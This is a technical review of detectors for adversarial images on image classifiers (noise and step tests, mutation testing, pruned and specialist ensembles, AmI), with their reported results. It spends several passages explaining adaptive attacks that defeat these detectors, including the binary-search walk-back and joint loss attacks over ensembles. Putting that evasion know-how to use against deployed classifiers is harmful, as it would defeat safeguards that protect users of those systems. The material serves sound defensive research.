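*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents the other detector from that year, which uses two properties of clean images. Random noise rarely changes their labels, but a gradient attack can change them in a few steps. The detector therefore treats vulnerability to attack as evidence that an image is clean. This second requirement should catch attackers who push an image too far into the wrong class.

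The detector applies a noise test and a step test, and rejects an image that fails either.

- The noise test adds Gaussian noise and computes the L1 distance between the two probability vectors, the same score as in feature squeezing. A large distance means rejection.
- The step test attacks the incoming image and counts the gradient steps until the label changes. It does this once with a chosen target class and once with any other class as the goal. A large count means rejection.

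Yu and colleagues knew that the noise test would not be enough on its own. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a loss that included the noise score, and after about 100 steps the scores began to overlap with those of clean images. But as the attacked images became more stable under noise, the number of steps needed to change their labels rose. By the 400th step of the attack, the step counts for the middle 40% of attacked images barely overlapped with those for the middle 40% of clean ones.

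This is why they believed the two demands conflict for an attacker. An adversarial image must lie well past the boundary it crossed to resist noise, but the further past it lies, the more steps it takes to bring it back. They cite theoretical work by Fawzi and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues arguing that nearly every natural image lies close to a boundary when the space has very many dimensions. If so, an adversarial image deep inside a class would be unlike most natural images.

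The adaptive attack minimized the sum of four terms. One produced the wrong label, another lowered the noise score, and the remaining two rewarded images whose label would change after a single gradient step. As predicted, the noise term came back down during the attack while a step term stayed high. Which test caught the attack depended on its step size, or learning rate. For the PGD version on ImageNet, with each test set to a false positive rate of 20%, the noise test caught 58.5% of attacks at the lowest learning rate and 6.6% at the highest. The targeted step test caught 20.5% at the lowest and 72.4% at the highest.

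In the worst case over all settings, the combined detector caught 49% of attacks on ImageNet at a 20% false positive rate, and 26.4% at 10%. On CIFAR-10, it caught 37.4% and 18.7% at the same false positive rates. It missed too many attacks and rejected too many clean images to be practical, and checking a clean image took about five seconds. Yu and colleagues acknowledged both problems and advised against using the detector on data like CIFAR-10, where networks tolerate less noise and images lie further from boundaries.

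The figures looked promising because rival detectors did much worse. Yu and colleagues ran a similar adaptive attack on the ImageNet version of feature squeezing, which earlier attackers had not targeted. At a 20% false positive rate, feature squeezing caught 0.3% of PGD examples and no C&W examples. The attacks in these tests could change each colour value by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255, which often leaves visible marks. With a limit of 0.03, the worst-case detection rate of their own detector on ImageNet rose to 57.1%.

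### Do the two demands really conflict?

Clean images satisfy both demands, so the two are compatible, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an L2 distance of 0.3. Yu and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per colour value on ImageNet. Such noise moves the image a long way in total, but almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. The component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1, however many pixels the image has, so the noise moves the image across the boundary about once in 700 tries.

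An attack, by contrast, can shift all of the roughly 150,000 colour values at once, each in the direction that moves the image toward the decision boundary. If the boundary depends on the values fairly evenly, a change of about 0.001 per value, or a quarter of one level out of 255, is enough to cross it.

The same arithmetic applies on both sides of the boundary. Real boundaries curve, and the noise test compares probabilities rather than labels, but nothing here prevents an adversarial image from being as far from the boundary as a clean one. The attack by Yu and colleagues may have placed its images too close to the boundary or too far from it.

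Tramèr and colleagues found two reasons to think the attack was weak. The four terms in its loss conflicted, and only one had an adjustable weight, so it probably outweighed the others. The code also used an unusual version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign. The raw gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$ when the network is confident, so the attack then hardly changes the input. They noticed the problem because two loss functions that normally perform about equally well gave very different results. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%.

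The step test used the same code. Its step count was meant to approximate the distance to the decision boundary, but it also depended on the size of the gradient. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr's group that they had left out the sign operation on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with it.

### Walking back to the right depth

Tramèr and colleagues abandoned the combined loss. They first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD, using the sign of the gradient, to make an adversarial image that the network classified with high confidence. This image passed the noise test but was too far from the decision boundary to pass the step test. They then searched along the straight line between it and the clean original for a point that passed both tests.

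A binary search finds the point quickly. If the current image is stable under noise but takes too many steps to change, the search moves towards the clean original. If it changes easily but fails the noise test, the search moves back towards the confident adversarial image. If it fails both tests, the attacker starts again with a new adversarial image. An earlier version, which tried 1,000 points along the line, took several minutes per image and sometimes missed points that a finer search would have found.

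The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no images flagged on either dataset. It needs no gradient through either test, so it avoids the difficulties that had hindered the combined loss.

These results apply to the limits that Yu and colleagues set, the main one of which was large enough to leave visible changes. Tramèr and colleagues give no separate figure for 0.03. The original claim still fails, because Yu and colleagues presented the conflict between the tests as fundamental, but it did not hold at their own limit.

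*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several detectors that use the step test in the opposite direction, flagging an image when its label changes after unusually few steps or an unusually small change. These detectors assume that an attack stops just past the boundary, as a low-confidence C&W attack does, while the rule of Yu and colleagues suits attacks that overshoot it. An attacker who can choose how far past the boundary to go can evade both kinds of detector.

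### Noise-based detectors in 2026

Recent detectors still add random noise to the input, and evaluations still differ in whether they include an adaptive attack. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies the method to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, using networks that only distinguish healthy from diseased images. The detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, takes the median result of eight tries and flags the image if the predicted probability changes by more than two standard deviations of the change seen on clean images.

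The detector caught an average of 94.8% of successful attacks, with 3.0% false positives, across three networks, three datasets and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool). All four attacks were static, and the iterative ones stopped as soon as the label changed, so they produced images just past the decision boundary, which are the easiest for any stability test to detect.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not run an adaptive attack. They argue that evading their method is as hard as creating an attack that resists noise, and they count "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among its strengths. But the 2019 experiments had already produced noise-resistant attacks, including one that passed a noise test with a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet. The medical detector also measures probabilities, so an attacker might evade it simply by making the network more confident, as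 Sharma and Chen did against feature squeezing. The attacks on medical images stayed within 0.01 per pixel, a tenth of the main limit in the ImageNet experiment, which makes evasion harder. It is unknown whether an adaptive attack could succeed within that limit, so the 94.8% result applies only to attackers who ignore the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, include attackers who know about the detector. Their detector protects models that match images with text. It combines stability under weak changes to the image with several other measurements of how the image matches a set of general phrases. They claim only that these responses are a useful complementary signal.

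*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) gives a more detailed adaptive result for world models, which predict future video frames so that a machine can plan its actions. The detector measures how large a correction the model's own denoising network computes for the predicted frames at low noise levels. Against static attacks, it reached an AUC of 89% for the smallest changes and 100% for larger ones. When the attacker added the detector's score to the loss with enough weight, the AUC fell below 50%, but the damage to the predictions also fell, from 0.279 to 0.064 on the paper's scale.

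The paper concludes that the defence holds because an attack that evades it does little harm. Neither 2019 detector did as well against its strongest attack. But the attack here minimised a weighted sum of damage and detection score, and using a sum of competing terms also made the detector of Yu and colleagues look robust. An attack that first causes the full damage and then searches for a version with a normal detection score might keep more of the damage.

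## Mutated copies and separately trained models

Some detectors leave the image unchanged and compare the victim network's predictions with those of other classifiers. The other classifiers can be slightly damaged copies of the victim, heavily pruned copies, networks trained on different sets of classes, or networks with another architecture. The more the models differ, the harder it should be for one small change to the image to fool them all in the same way. But models that differ more also disagree more often about clean images, which tends to cause false alarms.

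### Model mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to judge a set of tests. They plant small faults in a program and count how many the tests catch. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, turned the technique into a detector. They damage the victim network slightly at random, many times over, and count how many of the damaged copies, or mutants, change the label of the incoming image. For a network $f$ and mutants $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the label change rate is

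$$\varsigma(x) = \frac{\text{number of mutants with } f_i(x) \neq f(x)}{n}$$

They tried four ways of making a mutant, none of which needs any retraining:

- Gaussian fuzzing replaces some weights with random draws from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of their layer.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights of some neurons.
- Neuron switch exchanges the weights of neurons in the same layer.
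- Neuron activation inverse multiplies the weights of some neurons by −1.

The mutations alter the networks only slightly. A mutation rate of 5% inverts 12 of the MNIST network's 236 neurons, and a rate of 0.5% inverts 40 of the CIFAR-10 network's 7,914. Wang and colleagues also discarded any mutant whose test accuracy fell below 90% of the original network's.

With 500 mutants made by neuron activation inverse at those rates, the average label change rates were:

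| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly labelled | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Clean, wrongly labelled | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| FGSM | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| JSMA | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| C&W, L2 | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |

Wang and colleagues argue that most attacked images lie just past a decision boundary, so a mutated model whose boundary has shifted slightly may classify them correctly. This explanation also fits dropout.

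The second row of the table supports this explanation. It covers images that the network misclassified without any attack, and on CIFAR-10 their labels changed more often than those of FGSM examples. The label change rate therefore measures how insecure a label is, whatever the cause.

That makes it useful for finding ordinary mistakes, and researchers still use disagreement this way. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compares a finished network with up to 30 copies saved earlier in its training. It ranks unlabelled test images by how much the predictions vary between copies and how narrowly the top class leads in the final one, so that engineers can check the most likely errors first. On the paper's main measure of how early errors appear in the ranking, the method beat its competitors by 1.5% to 16.6%. Finding ordinary errors is much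 easier than catching an attacker, because the errors don't adapt to the detection method.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

A few dozen mutants are often enough to decide whether an image is adversarial, so running hundreds on every image would waste computation. Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a score after each mutant's label and stops once the score is decisive.

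Let $h$ be the threshold for the label change rate and $\delta$ a small margin around it. After $n$ mutants, of which $z$ have changed the label, the score is

$$R = \frac{(h-\delta)^z \, (1-h+\delta)^{n-z}}{(h+\delta)^z \, (1-h-\delta)^{n-z}}$$

The numerator is the probability of the observed sequence if the true rate is slightly below the threshold, and the denominator is the probability if it is slightly above. A small $R$ therefore suggests an attack. If the designer allows a 5% chance of each kind of error, the test flags the image when $R$ falls to 1/19 (about 0.053) and accepts it when $R$ reaches 19.

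Suppose $h$ is 6% and $\delta$ is 0.6 percentage points, which is close to the setting for CIFAR-10. Each mutant that changes the label multiplies $R$ by 0.054/0.066, or 0.82. Each mutant that keeps it multiplies $R$ by 0.946/0.934, or 1.013. For an attacked image whose label changes in two mutants out of five, a run might go like this:

| Mutants so far | Label changes | $R$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
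| 10 | 4 | 0.48 | continue |
| 20 | 8 | 0.23 | continue |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 | continue |
| 40 | 16 | 0.055 | continue |
| 41 | 17 | 0.045 | flag |

Clean images take longer because one label change offsets nearly 16 agreements. Even an image whose label never changes needs 231 mutants before $R$ reaches 19.

The next table gives the results at the most sensitive threshold, averaged over the attacks and the wrongly labelled images.

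| Mutation | MNIST detected | MNIST false positives | CIFAR-10 detected | CIFAR-10 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation inverse | 96.4% | 10.3% | 90.6% | 26.0% |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 94.9% | 9.2% | 85.5% | 20.7% |
| Weight shuffling | 91.4% | 7.1% | 74.8% | 18.4% |
| Neuron switch | 83.9% | 5.3% | 56.6% | 15.4% |

The best method needed about 74 mutants per adversarial image on MNIST and 86 on CIFAR-10. With the mutants made in advance, checking an image took less than a tenth of a second.

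The paper's introduction gives the 96.4% and the 90.6% but not the false positives, and a detector that rejects a quarter of clean photographs is of little use. The test raises false alarms on 26% of clean images despite its 5% error limits because those limits apply only to deciding whether an image's label change rate is above the threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold just above the average rate for clean images. Many clean images have rates well above that average, so the test correctly places them above the threshold even though they are not adversarial. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more attacks through and requires more mutants.

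None of the attacks accounted for the detector. The C&W loss had no confidence margin, so the C&W examples ended up barely across the decision boundary. Feature squeezing also did very well against examples of that kind.

### Pruned copies

A mutant takes as much computation to run as the original network and has nearly the same decision boundaries. In *GGT* (graph-guided testing), Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to fix both problems by replacing mutants with pruned networks. GGT divides the channels of each layer into 64 groups and draws a random graph in which every group connects to only three others. It cuts the connections that are missing from the graph, about 95% of the total, and then trains the pruned network again. Each new graph gives a different network.

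Retraining moves the decision boundaries much further than a light mutation does. It also lowers accuracy somewhat. The weakest CIFAR-10 copies reach about 85%, compared with 93% for the full network.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods with a limit of 100 models per image.

| | Mutants | Pruned networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all examples detected | 74.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, high-confidence examples detected | 58.7% | 94.3% |
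| CIFAR-10, average models used | 51 | 30 |
| SVHN, all examples detected | 44.8% | 94.5% |
| SVHN, high-confidence examples detected | 32.6% | 91.7% |
| SVHN, average models used | 77 | 29 |

A pruned network needs about 5% of the computation of a mutant, so running 30 pruned networks takes roughly as much computation as 1.6 passes through the full network. Almost every other detector that relies on repeated predictions needs more.

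The limit of 100 models probably hurt mutation testing, which originally allowed 500. An average of 77 mutants on SVHN suggests that many runs reached the limit without a decision. But the pruned networks also had higher AUCs, which don't depend on the stopping rule. For FGSM on SVHN, their AUC was about 98%, compared with 88% for the better of two mutation methods.

The fall from 74.7% to 58.7% fits the idea that mutants detect only images near a decision boundary. But the high-confidence examples were a mild test. They had a probability above 90%, which requires a gap of only about 2.2 between the top two logits when the other classes have negligible probability. Sharma and Chen used margins of 30 to 50 to get most of their C&W examples past feature squeezing.

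Chen and colleagues suggest that many defences fall to adaptive attacks because most rely on a single model, which is easy to target. They didn't run an adaptive attack on their own detector to test whether multiple models are harder to target. Four years earlier, He and colleagues had attacked a defence made of 21 separately trained networks.

### An ensemble of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné (2017) proposed that defence in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*. They had noticed that attacks push images of each class towards only a few other classes, so they made FGSM examples from training images and counted which wrong labels each class received. For every class, they put the wrong labels that made up at least 80% of the errors into one subset and all remaining classes into another. Ten classes give 20 subsets. They trained a specialist network for each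 subset, using only images from its classes, and added a generalist trained on all ten classes.

Every class belongs to exactly one subset in each of the ten pairs, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. The voting rule has two cases:

- If all eleven networks that can vote for a class do so, the ensemble averages the probabilities from those eleven.
- If no class gets all its possible votes, the ensemble averages the probabilities from all 21 networks.

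The system then rejects any image whose top probability is below 50%, because a single dissenting vote is enough to lower the average to 50% or less. Suppose one of the eleven networks that can vote for "dog" votes for something else. It gives "dog" at most half of its probability, and the ten specialists that were not trained on dogs give it none. Even if the other ten networks that can vote for "dog" are completely certain of it, the average is at most 10.5/21, or 50%.

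The designers expected an attack to produce such disagreement because they had separated each class from the classes it is usually mistaken for. If an attack makes a cat look like a dog, at least one specialist trained on cats cannot output "dog". But the voting rule does not let this specialist block the label. "Dog" needs votes only from the eleven networks that can output it, and some of those were not trained on cats.

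Abbasi and Gagné tested the ensemble on adversarial examples made against a separate network. The ensemble's confidence was below 50% on most of those it misclassified, though on CIFAR-10 it also became less confident on some clean images. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2020) later gave figures for a revised version. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that each system accepted with a wrong label when the attack used a network outside all three systems.

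| Dataset and attack | One network | Five ordinary networks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 48.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| MNIST, C&W with $\kappa = 40$ | 41.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 88.7% | 72.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 59.4% | 36.6% | 25.7% |

In three of the four rows, most of the improvement comes from having several networks, and specialisation adds less. Against DeepFool, specialisation adds slightly more than the extra networks do. On CIFAR-10, the specialists mishandled 21.3% of clean images, either by accepting a wrong label or by rejecting a right one, compared with 12.1% for the single network.

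### The attack on the specialists

He and colleagues picked a random target class $t$ for each MNIST digit and added up the losses of the networks that can vote for it:

$$\text{minimise } \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j \,:\, t \in U_j} J(F_j(x'), t)$$

Here $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $F_j$ was trained on, and $J$ is the loss, computed from logits, for not predicting the target label. The attack omits the ten specialists that can't vote for $t$, because the rule doesn't count their votes once the other eleven agree.

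The attack succeeded on every digit. He et al. kept only adversarial examples with a confidence above 99.97%, the ensemble's average on clean digits, although 50% would have been enough to pass. The average L2 distortion was 3.87. Fooling a single generalist network with similarly high confidence took a distortion of 3.65, so adding the other networks increased the required distortion by only 6%.

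The design did worst on the confusions its specialists were meant to catch. In 33 of the examples, the random target was a class that the true digit is often mistaken for, and those examples needed an average distortion of only 3.06.

The test covered only MNIST because the networks Abbasi and Gagné described weren't accurate enough on CIFAR-10 to be confident even about clean images. A distortion of 3.87 on a digit is large enough for people to begin to notice. But fooling the single network at a similar level of confidence took almost as much distortion, so the ensemble added little.

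The 2020 paper reports more encouraging results against attackers with full access. Iterated FGSM, for example, succeeded on 13.6% of MNIST digits and 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images. But these attacks took at most ten steps and followed the gradient of the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so they had the same scale problem as the first attack on dropout. Summing separate logit losses avoids this problem, and He and colleagues had published an attack that does so three years earlier.

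Abbasi and colleagues tested a specialists ensemble against C&W examples made on a second ensemble, a replica of the first. The defending ensemble rejected 74 of 100 adversarial digits and accepted 26, some of them so distorted that they could mislead a person. This result doesn't contradict the other paper's, because the attacker there had the defender's own networks.

### Two different architectures

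The specialists all share one architecture, but Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) argue in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* that the architecture should differ too. They consider dropout and feature squeezing weak because every prediction comes from much the same network, so a gradient attack affects all the predictions alike.

Their detector uses just two classifiers. For MNIST, these are a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, and a fully connected network. For CIFAR-10, they are VGG16 and ResNet50, two standard designs with similar accuracy. The detector joins the two probability vectors and passes them to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between clean and attacked images. The detector can therefore pick up patterns of disagreement that a fixed rule would miss, but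 it needs adversarial examples for training.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Two architectures | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93% | 20.8% |
| BIM | 94% | 55.0% |
| JSMA | 97% | 88.5% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 77.4% |

The detector also worked on attacks that were not in its training data. On CIFAR-10, a version trained on any one of these four attacks was 89% to 93% accurate on the others. A version trained on blurred images was less accurate, at 67% on DeepFool.

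About half of the test images were adversarial, so the accuracy figures imply false positive rates of roughly 7% to 11%, compared with about 5% for feature squeezing. The rate in practice could be higher, because Monteiro and colleagues drew their images from the two classifiers' training data, and classifiers usually agree more on images they were trained on. Each of the two misclassifies about 8% of new CIFAR-10 images.

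The attacks are a bigger concern. For each image, Monteiro and colleagues chose one of the two classifiers at random and increased the distortion only until that classifier made a mistake, without trying to fool the other. An example that barely fools one network is the least likely to fool another, so the test mainly measured how rarely the weakest attacks transfer.

### Transferred attacks and joint attacks

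Whether separate models disagree on an adversarial example depends on how the attacker made it. In a transferred attack, the attacker optimises the example against one model and hopes it also fools the others. In a joint attack, the attacker optimises a single example against all the models at once.

Measured transfer rates vary widely. Abbasi and Gagné found that FGSM and DeepFool examples often fooled networks other than the one they were made for, but many examples from the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for the smallest possible change, did not. The MNIST examples that Carlini and Wagner made to withstand dropout fooled a separately trained network 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the distortion. An attacker who accepts a larger change can therefore get a higher transfer rate.

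Chen and colleagues mention one explanation for why separately trained networks make the same mistake, which comes from a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The paper attributes the mistake to the data rather than to any one network. Images contain faint patterns that people overlook but that help to predict the label. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns because doing so makes them more accurate. A small change to an image can replace the patterns of one class with those of another, which fools all the networks that learned them.

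If this account is right, a designer can't expect to remove the shared weakness by changing the starting weights or even the architecture. Removing it would require networks that don't use patterns that help them classify inputs.

A joint attack needs much less overlap between the models than a transferred attack does. To see why in a simplified case, suppose each network's boundary is flat near the image and lies at the same distance $d$ from it. Call the direction from the image straight to a network's boundary that network's fooling direction. Let $r$ be the cosine of the angle between any two networks' fooling directions, so $r = 1$ when they are identical and $r = 0$ when they are at right angles.

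An attacker who moves along the first network's direction approaches the second network's boundary at only a fraction $r$ of the speed, and has to travel $d/r$ to cross it. An attacker who knows all $n$ networks can move along the average of their directions, which crosses every boundary at a distance of

$$d \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}}$$

The table gives the distortion needed, as a multiple of $d$.

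| $r$ | Transfer to one other network | Joint attack on 2 | Joint attack on 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.26 | 1.77 |
| 0 | impossible | 1.41 | 3.32 |

Carlini and Wagner found that transferable CIFAR-10 examples needed about four times the usual distortion, which would correspond to $r = 0.25$. At that value, an attacker with access to both networks would need only 26% more distortion to fool both than to fool one. Even when transfer is impossible, a joint attack needs only 41% more. Real boundaries curve, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show how a detector can stop nearly every transferred example and still give little protection against an attacker who has both models.

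He and colleagues needed 6% more distortion to fool the specialists, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.88 across eleven networks. By this measure, training the networks on different classes did very little to make them differ.

He et al. measured the same contrast with three detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Gong et al. had trained a separate network on the pixels, Metzen et al. had trained one on the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman et al. had used the density estimate. The table shows how often examples made to evade one detector also evaded another.

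| Made to evade | Evaded Gong | Evaded Metzen | Evaded Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

If a defender ran all three and the attacker had prepared for only one, more than half of the examples would fail. When He and colleagues optimised against all three together, they evaded the combination with an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone, and both distortions are too small to notice.

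The papers on model mutation testing, graph-guided testing and bi-model mismatch, and the first paper on the specialists, report only attacks that ignore the other models. Their detection rates therefore apply only to attackers who don't know about the comparison. To attack the mutants jointly, an attacker could use the method that beat dropout, which is to sample some networks and sum their losses. This would probably need little extra distortion, since the mutants differ so little from the victim. Against two architectures, the attacker would add the two losses and aim for the same confident label from both, which is the kind of input the support vector machine has learned to accept. The pruned networks may be the hardest of the three to attack, because retraining makes them more varied and a defender could keep adding new ones.

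### Training for diversity

If ordinary training leaves the networks too similar, a designer can include diversity in the training objective. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reviews evidence that more diverse ensembles are more robust. Two similarity measures, cosine similarity and the double-fault measure, track robustness especially closely. The double-fault measure counts how often two models are wrong about the same input.

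According to Abbasi and colleagues, Kariyappa and Qureshi's (2019) method forces every pair of networks in the ensemble to have dissimilar fooling directions, which amounts to lowering $r$. Abbasi and colleagues object to the amount of computation, since training has to compare every pair on every image. The number of pairs grows from 10 with five networks to 210 with 21.

The calculation above suggests a limit to what this can achieve. If the attack directions for eleven networks were at right angles to one another, a joint attack would need 3.3 times the distortion that fools one network. He and colleagues needed a distortion of 0.21 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and 3.3 times that is 0.7, still well below the 1.1 that Carlini and Wagner judged invisible. Training could in principle make the directions cancel out, so that no single change to an image moves it towards every network's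 boundary. But the directions would have to cancel around every image and for every wrong class, while all the networks still learned to label the same photographs correctly.

The approach has so far performed poorly against adaptive attacks. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including an ensemble trained for diversity.

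## AmI: comparing a face recogniser with a version steered by facial features

AmI, introduced in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018), compares a face-recognition network with an altered copy of itself. Model mutation testing also compares a network with altered copies, but AmI's alterations are deliberate. It strengthens the neurons that respond to eyes, noses and mouths and weakens the others.

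Tao and colleagues hypothesise that a network identifies a clean photograph mainly from features people can see, while an adversarial example works through neurons that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. In their opening example, a C&W attack altered a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher, and VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, labelled it as the actor A. J. Buckley. Fisher's eyes, nose and mouth look the same in both versions, so the researchers reason that these features can't have produced the new label. If they are right, a copy of the network that relies more heavily on these features should still label the clean photograph "Fisher" but no longer label the altered one "Buckley".

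The reasoning has a gap because a nose that looks unchanged to a person can still produce different values in the neurons that respond to noses. Those neurons also depend on pixels that the attacker controls.

### Finding the attribute witnesses

Tao and colleagues call the neurons tied to a facial feature its attribute witnesses. To find them, they started with ten photographs, used software to outline the facial features, and had people label the outlines as left eye, right eye, nose or mouth. They then ran two tests on every neuron for each feature.

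For the nose, the substitution test pastes other people's noses onto the face and measures how much each neuron's value changes. A neuron passes if it changes by more than the median for its layer. The preservation test does the reverse and pastes the original nose onto other people's faces. Here a neuron passes if its value stays close to what it was on the original face, with a change no larger than the layer's median. The witnesses for feature $i$ in layer $l$ are the neurons that pass both:

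$$W_{i,l} = \{\, j : \Delta^{\text{sub}}_j > \operatorname{median}(\Delta^{\text{sub}}) \,\} \cap \{\, j : \Delta^{\text{pres}}_j \le \operatorname{median}(\Delta^{\text{pres}}) \,\}$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the change in neuron $j$, and each median covers all neurons in the layer. A majority vote over the ten photographs removes neurons that passed by chance.

The two tests exclude different neurons. A neuron that responds to skin tone may pass the substitution test, because pasting in another person's nose changes its value. It fails the preservation test, because its value also changes when the original nose appears on someone else's face. A neuron that barely responds to anything passes the preservation test and fails the substitution test.

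Tao and colleagues wanted neurons that change if and only if a facial feature, such as the nose, changes. Substitution tests the "if" part. The preservation test checks the "only if" part in an equivalent form, which is that if the nose stays the same, so does the neuron. Testing "only if" directly is hard because it would mean changing a neuron and observing what happens to the nose.

They also swapped noses instead of covering them with a blank rectangle. Covering the nose would reveal neurons that respond to whether a nose is present, but recognising a person depends on what the nose looks like.

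On any one photograph, each test alone keeps about half of a layer's neurons. Together, the tests left fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in every layer, though the layers have 64 to 4,096 neurons. To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from them alone whether a picture contained the feature. On one set of photographs it was right 93.5% to 99.0% of the time, depending on the feature. A classifier that used all 4,096 values from a late layer was right 83.0% to 95.5% of the time.

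The witnesses therefore carry information about eyes, noses and mouths. Some of the remaining neurons presumably respond to hair, skin or the shape of the jaw, which people can also see, so those neurons are interpretable too. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) asked about overlapping features, such as beards and eyeglasses, and called the difficulty of finding witnesses for them a major weakness.

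### Building the steered copy

AmI makes the steered copy by changing neuron values as an image passes through the network, one layer at a time, without any retraining. It reduces a non-witness neuron's value $v$ if $v$ is above the average for the witnesses in its layer:

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}} \cdot v$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' values, and $\alpha$ is 100. A neuron ten standard deviations above the mean loses 9.5% of its value, and one closer to the mean loses less. Every witness neuron gets a boost:

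$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right) v$$

The first term multiplies the value by $\epsilon = 1.15$. The second adds more for neurons that are strongly active, up to one extra $v$. The parameter $\beta$, set to 60, controls how quickly the addition grows, and a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger boost. Tao and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ using 100 clean images.

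A third change affects only non-witness neurons in the pooling layers, whose values form a grid. AmI trims the edges of the grid and stretches the rest back to full size. In one layer, it cuts a 28 by 28 grid to 24 by 24 and enlarges it again, effectively magnifying the picture inside the network by about 17%. Liu and colleagues had exposed C&W examples with an even smaller enlargement, so part of AmI's success may come from this step and have little to do with facial features.

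The detector runs both networks on each photograph and flags it if they identify different people. It compares only the top labels, so there is no threshold to adjust. The balance between missed attacks and false alarms depends on how strongly $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ alter the steered copy.

### Results on VGG-Face

Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples with each of seven attacks. Two were new to this line of work. One placed a printed-looking patch on the image, and the other drew patterned glasses on the face. They ran two versions of each of the five targeted attacks, one aimed at the first identity in the network's list and the other at the identity after the correct one. The table gives the detection rate for each version.

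| Attack | AmI | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97%, 98% | 77%, 71% |
| Glasses | 85%, 85% | 73%, 58% |
| C&W, L0 | 91%, 95% | 68%, 65% |
| C&W, L2 | 99%, 99% | 60%, 50% |
| C&W, L-infinity | 97%, 100% | 42%, 37% |
| FGSM (untargeted) | 91% | 36% |
| BIM (untargeted) | 90% | 20% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 9.91% | 23.32% |

AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples on average, compared with 55% for feature squeezing. On 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity faces, AmI wrongly flagged 8.97% as adversarial and feature squeezing 28.43%.

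Feature squeezing usually has a false positive rate of about 5%, so a rate of 23% suggests that nobody had calibrated it for this network. But proper calibration would also have lowered its detection rate, and AmI would still have performed better on these attacks.

The ablations are more informative. Tao and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time, and the detection rates below are averages over the same attacks.

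| Version | Detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 94% | 9.91% |
| Witnesses from substitution alone | 95% | 20.41% |
| Witnesses from preservation alone | 90% | 30.61% |
| Weakening only | 89% | 7.87% |
| Strengthening only | 58% | 2.33% |
| Without left-eye witnesses | 92% | 18.37% |
| Without right-eye witnesses | 90% | 18.08% |
| Without nose witnesses | 93% | 27.41% |
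| Without mouth witnesses | 91% | 20.99% |

Using both tests instead of one cuts false alarms by half or more and barely affects detection. Either test alone selects too many neurons, and strengthening all of them makes the copy mislabel clean faces.

Tao and colleagues concluded from the last four rows that AmI is robust to the choice of features, since the detection rate mostly fell by less than 5%. They did not discuss the false alarms, which nearly doubled without the witnesses for one eye and nearly tripled without those for the nose. The increase without the nose witnesses supports part of their account, because it suggests that the steered copy needs the nose neurons to recognise clean faces.

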